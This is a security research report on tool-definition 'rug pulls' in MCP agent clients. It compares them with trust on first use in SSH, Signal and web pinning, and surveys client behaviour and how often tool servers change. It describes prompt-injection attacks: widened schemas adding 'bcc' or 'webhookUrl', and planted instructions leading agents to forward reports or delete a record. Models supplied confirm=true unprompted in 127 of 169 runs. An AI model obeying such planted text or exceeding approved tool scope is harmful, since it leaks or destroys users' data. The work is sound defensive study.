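*ETDI* combines both kinds of record. The client first checks the publisher's signature on the definition. If the tool is new, the client asks the user to approve it, then stores the version number, a hash of the definition and the permissions it requires. When a higher version arrives, the client asks again. If the content changes but the version number doesn't, the client reports tampering and asks again. So the user gets a prompt about `bcc` even if the publisher has properly signed the new version. If a server presents a version older than the approved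 one, *ETDI* leaves the response to the client's policy.

The publisher's key can come with the client software, from a trusted registry of keys or through certification authorities, rather than from the server at first contact. Like SSH's host certificates, this has the drawback that somebody has to run the registry or authority. The user still has to judge the first definition herself. Trail of Bits points out that *ETDI* requires both client makers and server publishers to make changes, while Trail of Bits' own program works with any existing server.

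*ETDI* also tries to cover more than the tool's definition. A publisher can include a hash of the server's interface contract, a formal description of the requests the server accepts and the replies it gives. Changing the contract then forces a new version and a new approval prompt. But a mail server can start copying messages without changing its contract, and the wallpaper program that *ETDI* uses as an example of a rug pull can also change what it does without changing its contract. *ETDI* requires a new version for any change in what a tool does, but the client can't detect when a hostile publisher ignores that rule.

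A design can avoid trust on first use for a server's identity and still rely on it for the server's tools. Metere has the client check a signed statement about each server against keys that the organisation installed in advance, so the client never accepts an unknown server. But the paper acknowledges that an admitted server can change its tools and still pass the identity check. It leaves this problem to a separate monitor, which records each tool when it is first observed after admission and compares later versions with that record.

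### An adversary who can wait

The network attacker that SSH guards against must intercept the first login, because the stored key shuts him out afterwards. A hostile tool publisher can choose when to attack, and first contact is a poor time because the user may be reading the definition, reviewers may be testing the server, and few people have installed it. A publisher who behaves well for a year collects more users, many of whom have clicked "always allow". First use, the riskiest moment in SSH, may therefore be the safest for a tool, and a clean inspection then is weak evidence of how the tool will behave later.

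A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a publisher who has behaved well so far turns hostile on any given day with probability *h*. This can also stand for a sale to a dishonest buyer or the theft of the publisher's account. If the client never compares anything, the chance that the user is exposed within *t* days is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

Now let the client compare definitions. Suppose that a share *v* of hostile turns alter the definition, and that the user heeds a share *r* of the resulting alarms. The client and user together stop a fraction *vr* of the turns, so *h*(1 − *vr*) takes the place of *h*. (This assumes that a user who drops a tool replaces it with an equally risky one. If she doesn't replace it, the results below barely change.)

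With *h* = 0.0001, the exposure over a year is 3.6% without any comparison. If half of hostile turns alter the definition and the user heeds half of the alarms, the exposure falls only to 2.7%. These values are illustrative, not estimates of how publishers or users behave.

| Share of turns that alter the definition (*v*) | Share of alarms heeded (*r*) | Exposure after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 3.6% |
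| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |

Exposure also grows over time, whereas in the earlier model of SSH it stayed the same however often an obedient user connected. For the mail tool with *v* and *r* at one half, it rises from 2.7% after one year to 12.8% after five. If the client compares nothing, the five-year figure is 16.7%. A user with 20 such tools from independent publishers has a 42% chance of being exposed to at least one hostile turn within a year, or 52% without the comparison.

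Treating *v* as a constant makes pinning look more effective than it is, because the publisher influences *v*. If most clients compared definitions, a careful attacker would avoid editing them, which is easier when the tool already receives the data the attacker wants. The mail tool handles every message in full, so its publisher can copy messages without changing the definition. Skylark, the weather server, receives only place names, so its publisher would have to change the definition to get the user's appointments. Comparing definitions therefore protects better against tools that start with little access than against those that handle sensitive data from the first day.

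The publisher can also request more than the tool needs from the start. A `bcc` argument looks normal in a mail tool, so a user would probably approve it in the first version. The stored hash would then cover the argument that the publisher intends to misuse.

Defenders of pinning can reply that it was never meant to reveal a publisher's intentions. jkelly-dev1 writes that a pin "proves UNCHANGED" and "never proves SAFE". But pinning does stop an attack that is otherwise very easy. If the client doesn't compare a tool's definition with the approved one, a publisher can edit one sentence on a server and get it to every user's model within minutes. That sentence can direct the model to misuse other tools, as in the Trail of Bits demonstration. If the client blocks changed definitions, the publisher can still misuse whatever the tool receives or plant instructions in its results, but can no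 longer use the definition to ask for more without the user's knowledge.

A comparison also leaves evidence. MCPProxy keeps the previous description and schema beside the current ones and logs each change. If thousands of people use a server, only one of them has to read the new text carefully and warn the others. A publisher with a reputation to lose therefore has some reason not to risk exposure, even if most users approve the change without looking.

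Relying on the model's own caution is a poor substitute for storing a hash of the approved schema. jkelly-dev1 gave two models a tool whose schema had been changed to add a callback address on an outside server and allow undeclared arguments. Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six. It did not use the callback address, but it sent a ticket number that the approved schema had no field for. Six trials per model on one task can't establish how either behaves in general, but a stored hash would have flagged the change for both.

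How much of this benefit users get depends on *r*, the share of alarms they heed. Blocking a tool should help, because it stays blocked if the user ignores the notice, whereas a warning lets her keep using it. But she may want the tool back quickly, and MCPProxy has a single command that approves every changed tool on a server. Where servers change often, Trail of Bits expects alert fatigue to make users miss signs of an attack or abandon the protection. It recommends that an organisation's security engineers review changes to those servers centrally.

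## How trust on first use fared with SSH, messaging and web users

A stored key protects people best when they check the first fingerprint and take later warnings seriously. Studies of SSH and messaging apps suggest that few users do either. On the web, where browsers did the checking, key pinning failed because hardly any site operators adopted it.

### How often SSH users verify a key

In *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, Gutmann (2011) describes his plan to test whether SSH users would notice a "fuzzy" fingerprint, which an attacker makes by generating keys until one has a fingerprint that looks much like the real one. To get a baseline, he asked support staff at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users how many had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it changed, over the past several years. The staff couldn't recall a single case or find any record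 of one. Gutmann dropped the experiment because users could hardly do worse with similar fingerprints than they had with completely different ones.

This result relies on recollection, and support staff may have forgotten a few calls. Some users may also have asked a colleague or looked up the key on an internal web page. Gutmann doesn't report how many keys changed or how many people saw a warning. He asked only about changed keys, so his result isn't direct evidence about first connections. If all the changes were legitimate, the users who ignored the warnings came to no harm.

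Still, the result would be surprising if users commonly called support. If 3,000 users had each met one changed key and the staff knew of every call, zero calls would put the share of users who called below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the staff had forgotten nine calls in ten, the limit would rise to about 1%.

Gutmann also describes an attack program that exploited users' habits at first contact. SSH then had two protocol versions with separate keys, and the attacker's machine offered a different version from the real server's. The client had no stored key for that version, so the user got the mild question about an unknown host instead of the alarming warning about a changed key.

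### Servers whose keys change every day

Tatu Ylonen, who designed SSH, came to consider trust on first use suitable for "small static environments with tech-savvy users" but not for large networks that change all the time (Ylonen, 2019, *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements*). He writes that an organisation with 100,000 servers might easily reinstall 2,000 of them every day, typically with new host keys.

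That example is an illustration, but it shows how quickly warnings lose their value. At that rate, each server gets a new key about every 50 days. If reinstallations happen at random, someone who logs in to one of these servers once a week will find a changed key about 13% of the time. Unless attacks are common, nearly all of these warnings will be false alarms.

An organisation can collect all its servers' keys and copy them to every client. Ylonen reports that a product from the early 2000s did this reasonably well for up to a few thousand servers. With tens of thousands, the key files grew to many megabytes, and clients had to search them at every login. Laptops that rarely connected to the company network also missed updates.

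Another way to keep warnings rare is to give many hosts the same key. Ylonen came across a technically skilled organisation where 30,000 hosts shared one. Reinstalling one of those hosts needn't trigger a warning, but anyone who copied the private key from one could impersonate all the others.

Ylonen draws on his work with dozens of large companies, most of which had no system for managing host keys. He has a commercial interest, since the company he founded sells key-management software. His claim that users don't check fingerprints rests on Gutmann's article and his own experience, so it is only partly independent evidence.

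### Fingerprints in the DNS

Operators could publish SSH fingerprints in the DNS so that users don't have to compare them themselves, but very few do. Neef and Wisiol (2022), in *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*, looked for these records in a list of popular domains and in domain names from public logs of website certificates.

| | Popular domains | Names from certificate logs |
|---|---|---|
| Names checked | 953,147 | 136.5 million |
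| With SSH fingerprints in the DNS | 105 | 17,672 |
| ...and a reachable SSH server | 72 | 11,524 |
| ...and at least one matching fingerprint | 63 | 10,378 |
| ...and a valid DNSSEC signature | 28 | 3,896 |

In both samples, about one name in 10,000 had the records, and about one in 35,000 had records that a client could safely rely on. Many of the names probably belong to websites whose visitors have no use for SSH, so uptake among SSH operators must be higher. It is still low for a feature that OpenSSH had supported for nearly 20 years. Operators gain little by publishing the records because OpenSSH ignores them by default, and so few operators publish them that users have little reason to turn the check on.

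The records also go out of date. Hennig, Neef and Mayer, in *Fix it*, scanned 26.5 million German domain names and found fingerprints for 0.04% of them. They could reach an SSH server at 3,267 names, and half of those had mismatched fingerprints or lacked DNSSEC. In March 2024, they sent 518 emails to the owners of misconfigured names. In the 350 cases they could analyse, about 27% of owners corrected the fault within roughly five weeks. Every owner in the study got an email, so the study can't show how many would have acted without one.

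Replies from fifty owners help explain the low figure. Sixteen didn't consider the fault a problem for them, and seven couldn't fix it because their hosting provider didn't support DNSSEC. Some owners who did act deleted the records instead of fixing them. When a record is faulty or missing, OpenSSH falls back on asking the user to check the fingerprint by hand.

### When people do compare fingerprints

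Even people who compare fingerprints sometimes miss a difference. *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues, 2016) reports an online experiment that recruited 1,047 people and evaluated the 1,001 who passed attention checks. Participants saw a business card and a phone, each showing a "security code", and judged whether the codes matched. Four of the 40 comparisons that counted simulated an attacker who had found a near match in which 80 of 112 bits were the same.

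| Format | Average time | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (digits and the letters a to f) | 11.2 s | 10.4% |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | 10.2 s | 8.5% |
| Decimal digits | 10.6 s | 6.3% |
| Words from the PGP list | 13.0 s | 8.8% |
| Words from the Peerio list | 8.7 s | 5.7% |
| Generated sentences | 12.3 s | 3.0% |

The paper's text gives slightly lower figures, 10.1% for hexadecimal codes and 2.0% for sentences. By either set of figures, sentences such as "Your line works for this kind power cruelly" clearly did better than the hexadecimal strings that SSH programs had long displayed. Since version 6.8, OpenSSH has displayed a mix of capital and small letters, digits and symbols, which the study didn't test.

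Real users would probably miss more attacks than these participants did. The participants knew their task was to spot mismatches, and one in ten of their comparisons was a mismatch. In pilot tests, people who saw attacks more often were better at detecting them, and an SSH user may never see one.

Dechand and colleagues stress that they didn't test whether people are willing to compare fingerprints. That willingness probably matters more than the fingerprint's format. If one user in a hundred compares fingerprints, replacing hexadecimal codes with sentences raises the share of all users who detect a near match from 0.90% to 0.97%.

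Other experiments confirm that the format of key fingerprints matters when people do compare them. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*, 661 people compared fingerprints under conditions meant to be realistic. A simulated attack succeeded 6% of the time with the best configuration and 72% with the worst.

A longer fingerprint is harder to imitate but also harder to compare. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) had 162 people compare codes of 20, 40 or 60 digits, the last being the format used by the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp. Some pairs differed in only one block of five digits, and people missed significantly more of these differences in longer codes. However, an attacker would need about 2^95 hash computations to produce such a near match for a 60-digit code, so the extra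 errors matter only against an extremely powerful attacker.

### A changed key in Signal

Signal stores each contact's key and warns the user if it later changes. *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (Schröder, Huber and colleagues, 2016) tested how 28 computer science students in Vienna responded to such a warning. Each student used Signal on an Android phone to chat with "Bob", a researcher in another room. Partway through, the researchers intercepted the connection and replaced Bob's key with their own. Signal then stopped delivering the student's messages and displayed a notice about Bob's new identity.

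The researchers made verification easier than it is in ordinary life. In a pilot with six people from their own research groups, nobody managed to compare keys. For the main study, the researchers added a short explanation of Signal, asked the students to verify Bob's identity, and told them they could call Bob into the room.

All 28 students noticed the error, but 21 failed to compare the keys correctly. Thirteen of those 21 still believed they had verified Bob. Six of them thought that accepting the new key in the dialog verified him. Four others met Bob in person or questioned him by phone or chat, which may confirm his identity but not that the key is his.

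Comparing the keys correctly didn't always help either. Seven students did so and got a message that verification had failed. One student who saw the failure message asked, "Well great, and now what?" Three of the seven suspected some kind of attack, and three thought the app was malfunctioning.

The sample was small, and the app was partly to blame because its key page displayed two long strings without explaining what to do with them. Later studies of messaging apps, which Turner and colleagues summarise, found that rewording the task and redesigning the screens helped people carry it out. However, Schröder and colleagues expect other people to do worse than their participants, who were technically trained and explicitly told to verify.

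A contact's key also changes for harmless reasons, such as when the contact reinstalls the app. WhatsApp, which had adopted Signal's encryption protocol, left key-change notices off by default at the time. Schröder and colleagues assume its developers didn't want to confuse users. The default prevents false alarms, but users who keep it also get no notice of an attack.

### GitHub's new host key

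In March 2023, the code-hosting service GitHub discovered that the private half of its RSA host key had briefly been visible in a public GitHub repository. According to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023), the company had no reason to believe anyone had misused the key, but replaced it as a precaution at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March. Clients that relied on the old RSA key then refused to connect and displayed SSH's standard warning about a possible attack. Clients that used one of GitHub's other two host keys were unaffected.

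After GitHub replaced the key, SSH warned users who had the old one on file when they connected to the real GitHub, but it would not have warned them about an impostor with a copy of the leaked key. GitHub couldn't delete the old key from users' computers, so each user remained at risk until they removed it.

Users couldn't determine from the warning alone which explanation was right. On a mailing list for developers of the programming language Perl, Dave Mitchell asked whether GitHub had changed its key or he was seeing "a genuine man-in-middle attack". In the thread *github changed ssh key?*, Mottram (2023) replied with a link to GitHub's announcement. Mitchell had checked through another channel, as SSH's designers recommend. So some users do check, at least when a major service changes its key and they know where to ask.

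GitHub told users to delete the old key. They could then add the new one by copying it from the announcement or by running a command that downloaded it from GitHub's website. Both methods rely on the website's certificate, so users depended on certificate authorities to confirm an SSH key. A user who deleted the old key and typed "yes" at the next login was again trusting a key without checking it, at a time when a new key would arouse no suspicion.

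Automated jobs had no user present to approve GitHub's new key. After Johnson (2023) alerted a mailing list hosted by Argonne National Laboratory with *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, one participant reported more than 100 emails about failed jobs. Some jobs on GitHub's automation service were also at risk of failing because a widely used component needed an update to work with the new key. GitHub updated the component, but users who had pinned it to an exact version had to change their settings themselves.

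### The end of pinning on the web

HTTP Public Key Pinning avoided the problem of careless users, because browsers enforced the pins and gave visitors no way to click past an error. But site operators had to choose the pins, and few did. *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017), the proposal to drop the feature from Google's Chrome browser, cites an August 2016 scan that found it on 375 of the million most popular sites. Another 76 used a trial mode that reported mismatches without blocking anyone.

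Palmer gives several reasons for removing pinning. Operators struggled to choose pins that would always work, because browsers differ in which certification authorities they trust, and authorities reorganise their certificate chains without consulting the sites. A bad choice could make a site unusable, and needless errors could teach users to ignore real ones. An attacker with a fraudulent certificate could also set hostile pins for a site that had never used pinning, although Palmer knew of no confirmed or rumoured case.

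The Register's *RIP HPKP* (2017) also mentions the risk of administrators locking out visitors by mistake. The proposal doesn't name a site where this happened, but one reply to it describes a site that locked visitors out on purpose. Cyph, an encrypted messaging service, applied trust on first use to its application's code. It used pins to stop browsers from reconnecting after the first visit, so they kept running the copy they had already stored. A Chrome developer called the idea interesting but doubted that pinning was designed for it.

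Others who replied defended pinning or disputed Chrome's proposed replacement, Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that site owners can check for fraudulent certificates. Critics objected that the logs reveal a fraudulent certificate only after an authority has issued it, and that nobody watches them on behalf of small sites. One argued that a feature of this kind needs 10 or 15 years to catch on. When Palmer asked Mozilla to remove pinning from Firefox too, in *Remove dynamic HPKP implementation*, one person replied that hostile pinning was "100% theoretical".

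The absence of known hostile pins is weak evidence that pinning was safe, since the feature was only a few years old. But the critics' case for keeping it was also weak, because few sites benefited while every site was exposed to the risk. Phillip Hallam-Baker gave a plausible reason for the low uptake in a reply to Palmer, writing that most sites worry far more about losing the ability to publish than about losing confidentiality. An operator who turned on pinning risked going offline in return for protection against a rare attack.

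Chrome removed pinning in January 2019, and Firefox switched it off that November. In the Firefox announcement, *intent to unship*, Keeler (2019) writes that adoption was low largely because pinning had proved "too dangerous to use".

Pinning survived where the same people controlled the client and the server, or where the people behind each worked closely together. When Firefox dropped the header, it kept a built-in list of pins for Mozilla's own services and a few large companies, including Google and Facebook. Keeler notes that no outside site had asked to join the list for two and a half years. Mobile apps can also carry their own pins. Signal's Android app did, so Schröder and colleagues had to disable the check on their test phones before they could intercept messages.

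An app's developer knows which keys the server will use and can ship new pins in an update. The pins come with the app, so it can check the server's key even on the first connection. The user still has to get the genuine app and install its updates.

### Three separate failures

Trust on first use failed in three ways that are easy to confuse: users don't check the first contact, most alarms are false, and strict enforcement cuts off legitimate service. Any of these can occur without the others. Someone who runs one home server for ten years may never check its fingerprint and still never see a false alarm. Website pinning protected the first contact fairly well, but operators avoided it because they feared lockouts.

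People neglect the first check mainly because it interrupts their work and requires a trustworthy copy of the fingerprint from another source. A more readable format makes the check easier, but users still need that copy. Certificates, DNS records and built-in pins relieve users of the task, but only if an operator or software maker takes it on.

Even if every user understood every warning, false alarms would remain, because users can't control how often keys legitimately change. The more often ordinary software releases change tool definitions, the more false alarms tool approval will produce.

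Strict enforcement harms legitimate users when a change catches them unprepared, as GitHub's did. The client could avoid this by hiding the warning, but attacks would then go unnoticed too, and letting users override the block makes protection depend on their judgement again. Programs that block a changed tool until the user approves it allow such an override, much as Signal did, and in both cases accepting the change is the quickest way to get back to work. In the Signal study, four of the 28 students accepted the new key without reading the notice.

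## Tests of what agent clients do when an approved tool changes

Trust on first use depends on the client comparing what it receives later with what the user first accepted. In March 2026, *MCP-38* stated that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. That September, Ameur and colleagues checked eight products and ran the ones they could against a server built to change one of its tools.

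### A file reader that gains a web address

The test server offers a tool named `read_file`, whose input schema at first confines it to a sandbox, a restricted set of files. Partway through a session, the server removes that limit and adds an argument named `webhookUrl`, a web address that specifies where data is sent. The tool's name and description stay the same. The server then sends the standard notice that its tool list has changed, and the client fetches the list again and calls the tool with a value that only the new schema allows. A client that treated tools the way SSH treats host keys would refuse that call, or at least ask the user first.

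Ameur and colleagues ran four of the eight products this way. Of the other four, they judged VS Code from its source code and three from their documentation.

| Product | Version | Evidence | What happens when the schema widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | 1.31.0 | Run, source read | Gives the new list only to applications that ask for it, compares nothing, sends the call |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Run, source read | Passes on the notice only to applications that ask for it, sends the call |
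| Vercel AI SDK | 7.0.123 | Run, source read | Silent by default; an optional check reports a change |
| VS Code (agent mode) | 1.139.1 | Source read | The old approval still applies |
| Claude Code | 2.1.285 | Documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | 2.16120.0 | Documentation | Unknown; asks for approval tool by tool |
| Cursor | 3.22 | Documentation | Unknown; asks by default and pre-approves tools by name |
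| mcp-scan | 0.4.2 | Run, source read | No warning |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asks the user to approve the widened tool. But four of them, the three SDKs and mcp-scan, a scanner that users run separately, don't normally store a user's approval. The finding about clients that do store approvals therefore rests on VS Code and Claude Code, neither of which the researchers ran.

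The results for the developer kits still matter because they show what an application does if its developer adds no check for changed tools. An application built with these kits can compare a tool with the version that was approved, but its developer has to write that check.

VS Code derives a tool's identifier from its name and stores approvals under that identifier, so it treats the old and new versions of `read_file` as the same tool. Even a user who approves each call separately gets no notice that the web address is a new argument.

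Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also matches permissions to tools by name. Anthropic explains that a permission rule containing only a tool's name matches every use of that tool. When a server announces a change, Claude Code fetches the new tools automatically, according to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*. In some installations it also saves a server's tool list to disk between sessions. The saved list contains the old definitions needed to compare them with the new ones, but Anthropic describes it only as a way to avoid connecting at start-up.

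Ameur and colleagues also tested what can go wrong when a client accepts every change. Their mock server sends reports to a team's address, and its inbox contains a planted instruction to forward them to an outsider. In one scenario, the server later adds a way to copy in other recipients. A client that accepted the new schema sent the report to the outsider, while a client that had pinned the old schema blocked the call. Three other ways of widening a schema produced the same results. The test used a script that always obeyed the planted instruction in place of a model, so it shows that such attacks are possible but doesn't measure how often a real model would follow the instruction.

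### Closed clients and mid-session changes

Ameur and colleagues write that they couldn't observe Claude Desktop and Cursor because both are closed, but the basic test doesn't require source code. Someone could connect either application to the test server, approve `read_file`, trigger the change and watch the screen. Until somebody publishes such a test, the missing documentation is weak evidence about whether either application checks for changes, since a vendor might add a check without describing it.

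Documentation can also describe a client's behaviour incorrectly. In a post on Cursor's forum, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user reports that Cursor's command-line version ignored a server's change notice. The user's test server started with one tool and then added a second, which stayed unavailable until the session restarted. The user found the same behaviour in Claude Code, contrary to Anthropic's description. This may have been a fault in particular versions.

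Ignoring the notice only delays a rug pull. The next time the client fetches the list, it accepts the new definition without asking the user.

The user wanted the opposite of pinning, because some servers show a login tool first and reveal the rest afterwards. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, by Sørnes and Zubiaga, describes a change to the code editor Zed that responds to the same need. The change makes Zed reload tools whenever a server announces new ones. The description lists this as an improvement because users no longer have to restart the server. A client could reload automatically and still withhold altered tools until the user approves them, but developers of such servers aren't asking for that extra work.

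### Two products that compared definitions

The Vercel AI SDK added its optional check in July 2026 because of rug pulls, according to Vercel's release note, *ai@7.0.19*. One function computes a hash from each tool's title, description and input schema. It sorts the schema's fields first so that a change in their order doesn't cause a false alarm. A second function compares two sets of hashes and lists the tools that a server has added, removed or changed. A comment in the source code, which the security company Socket reproduces, tells developers to compute the first set of hashes "at trust time", after a person has reviewed the tools on first connection.

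This provides nearly all of trust on first use, but Vercel leaves the developer to store the hashes and decide how to handle a mismatch. An application that keeps its hashes only in memory will trust whatever it finds after each restart. One that only logs the mismatch will still call the tool. In the `read_file` test, the check correctly reported a change.

The hash omits annotations, the labels a server can use to mark its tools as read-only or destructive. Yao and colleagues found that VS Code doesn't ask for approval before calling tools marked read-only, and that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI doesn't ask if a tool is marked both read-only and not destructive. If an application combined such a rule with Vercel's check, a server could relabel a tool after the first review and turn off the prompt without the check detecting the change. A server that was hostile from the start could use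 the false label immediately.

Vercel warns in *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* that tool names, descriptions and schemas can change without notice. It also introduces a program that saves a server's current definitions as a fixed copy in the developer's application, so the application doesn't have to fetch them. A poisoned description published later doesn't reach the model, but the code behind the tool can still change.

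Invariant Labs made an earlier attempt to detect changed tools with its scanner mcp-scan, released on 11 April 2025, ten days after the company's warning about changing tools. According to *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the program found the servers in a user's settings files, connected to them and retrieved their tool descriptions. Its Tool Pinning feature hashed the tools so that a later scan could reveal changes. But the program ran only when the user started it, so an agent could use an altered tool many times before the next scan.

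Ameur and colleagues found that version 0.4.2 hashed only the description, so it gave no warning when the server changed only the schema of `read_file`. Version 0.4.6 removed pinning. The program is now called Agent Scan, and its publisher, the security company Snyk, describes it as a scanner that looks for prompt injections, malware and similar threats in what is currently installed. Such a scanner can catch a crude poisoned description at first contact, when pinning can't help. But without a record of the earlier version, it can't detect that a plausible argument such as `webhookUrl` is new.

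### Clients that never ask a first question

Many clients don't ask for approval by default, so the user has no approval to renew when a tool changes. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits, and 32 had no default approval step, including well-known applications such as Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n. If such a client also doesn't check whether a tool has changed, it offers less protection than SSH does even with `StrictHostKeyChecking` set to `no`.

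Closed-source clients can also skip the initial approval prompt. Claude Code normally asks the user for approval before it uses a server listed in a project's shared settings file, and a newly downloaded project can't approve its own servers. But according to Anthropic's documentation, it loads those servers without asking in scripted runs and cloud sessions, where it can't show the prompt.

A server could make up for this by using elicitation, a protocol feature in which the server sends a question and the client shows it to the user. To learn how often servers use it, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry. They took the 200 with the most GitHub stars and drew 800 at random from the remaining eligible ones.

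A program extracted 16,711 tools from these repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. Two language models then independently classified a sample of 366 flagged tools, with a third to settle disagreements, and labeled 269 as destructive. Two people checked 60 of the classifications and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation in 58. The researchers also examined 40 repositories more closely and found that the extraction program had missed most destructive tools, so they corrected their estimates.

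| What a destructive tool does by default | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Acts without any confirmation or label | 70% |
| Has a "destructive" label but never asks | 20% |
| Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but acts anyway if the client can't show the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation of their own (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain.

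Requiring confirmation adds little protection if the model can supply it. In the experiment with the planted instruction to delete a tax record, one version of the server required the argument `confirm=true`. Even when the planted text didn't mention that argument, the models supplied it and deleted the record in 127 of the 169 runs in which they attempted the deletion.

Servers and clients tend to rely on each other to ask the user for confirmation. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that use elicitation by default, and 130 of them can still run without a person's answer if the client can't show the question. They also quote the developer notes of a mapping server that skips its own confirmation because "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", although many clients don't do this.

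Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the 41 products with a server that could delete notes. One application and four developer kits deleted the note without asking. The other two, Crush and Codex CLI, showed a dialog in interactive use, and cancelling it stopped the deletion. These runs confirmed the researchers' reading of the code on whether each product asks. They are better evidence about finished applications than the `read_file` survey, but they test only whether a product asks, not what it does after a tool changes.

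Clients could ask that first question by default, before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. If every client did, the share of pairings between an open-source application and a destructive tool that lack human approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Users would also see many more prompts about harmless tools. For tools that the program had flagged but the models then judged harmless, applications now ask the user in 32.5% of pairings, and under this default they would ask in 82.6%. This default would not stop a rug pull if the client stored the user's answer under the tool's name.

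Yao and colleagues chose the 41 products mainly for their popularity, not at random. AI agents traced the approval code, and a second agent from another vendor reached the same result for all 20 products it checked. The researchers also cite Majeed and colleagues, who found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of MCP client applications on GitHub. That is close to the share in Yao and colleagues' own sample, where 8 of 25 applications (32%) apply a fixed approval rule by default, although the two studies used different methods.

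### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic has since moved many users away from approving calls themselves. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look risky. New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began in this mode from 14 August 2026. In late October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, so the survey's description of Claude Desktop may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists sessions on Enterprise plans and scripted runs among those that still start in manual mode.

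The classifier evaluates a proposed action rather than detecting changes to a tool, as a pin does, so it might block a call that sends a private file to an unknown web address even if the argument for that address was always in the schema. But the call may never reach the classifier because, according to Anthropic, permission rules still take effect first, except for rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code. A user's old rule allowing `read_file` by name would therefore seem to let the widened tool run without review by a person or the classifier.

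Anthropic justifies the change partly by pointing to how badly people review permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, most of which are probably harmless. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Of these testers, 13.6% refused the command, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

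Anthropic sells the product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and the study used shell commands, not altered tools. The study still suggests that many users would click through a re-approval request that looked like every other prompt. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. A request that appeared rarely and showed exactly what had changed might therefore get more attention.

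## Measurements of how often tool servers change and what asking again would cost

SSH's warning about a changed key loses its value on networks where servers frequently get new keys. A request to re-approve a tool has the same weakness if tools change often. Researchers who measured changes to tool servers in 2026 got results ranging from under 1% to more than half, mainly because they counted different things.

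### Changes to registry entries

The official MCP registry holds a short record of each server, with its name, a description of at most 100 characters, and the package or web address where clients can find it. It doesn't hold the tool definitions. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 snapshots of this registry over the 89 days from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Bharti hashed the whole record and the description separately for each of the 19,099 servers in the snapshots, then looked for hashes that changed.

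Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in at least one field and 3.3% changed their description. Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti observed over at least ten snapshot intervals, 75.2% never changed.

The same servers changed repeatedly, and the 5% that changed most often produced 61% of all changes. The daily rate is therefore a misleading guide to how many entries change over a month. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If each day's changes had fallen on servers at random, 36% of entries would have changed after 30 days, which is three times the actual figure.

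In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared the server versions that publishers had registered by August 2026. Of 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one version, and 51.1% of those had changed their description, packages or web addresses at some point. Kraishan classes 40.6% as having changed silently, which means that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed.

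That figure may overstate the risk to anyone who approves servers by name, because any rewording of the one-line description counts as a silent change. Of the roughly 3,600 servers that changed silently, 3,242 had a new description, which may often have meant much the same as the old one.

A more serious silent change is a move to another host, which 370 servers (4.2%) made while keeping their registry name. Kraishan assumes that most of these were routine migrations, but points out that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A client that looks up the address in the registry each time follows the server to the new host without asking the user, while one that saved the address at installation keeps calling the old host, which somebody else may later control.

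Changes of server address seem to be rare in any one month. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed 1,000 remote servers from the registry for 31 days in October and November. At the end, 984 still listed the same address, six listed a different one, nine had left the registry, and one no longer listed a usable address. Three of the six new addresses belonged to a single publisher. Wang and colleagues note that an operator can also replace the program behind an address without changing the address.

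### Changes to the tools themselves

A client that pins tools compares the definitions it receives, so registry entries are only indirect evidence of how often it would raise an alarm. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the definitions directly. It collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages, and compared the tools in each server's first version with those in its latest. Publishers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and dropped 22.1%, so fewer than half were unchanged. The most common change was a new tool description.

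| Study | What it compared | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | Registry entries of 19,099 servers | 30 days | 11.9% changed in some field, 3.3% in the description |
| Kraishan | Registry versions of 8,900 servers that had at least two | Up to 11 months | 40.6% changed meaning or destination silently |
| Wang and colleagues | Listed addresses of 1,000 remote servers | 31 days | 0.6% listed a different address |
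| Liu and colleagues | Tool definitions of 515 packages | First version to latest | 32.5% of initial tools modified, 22.1% dropped |

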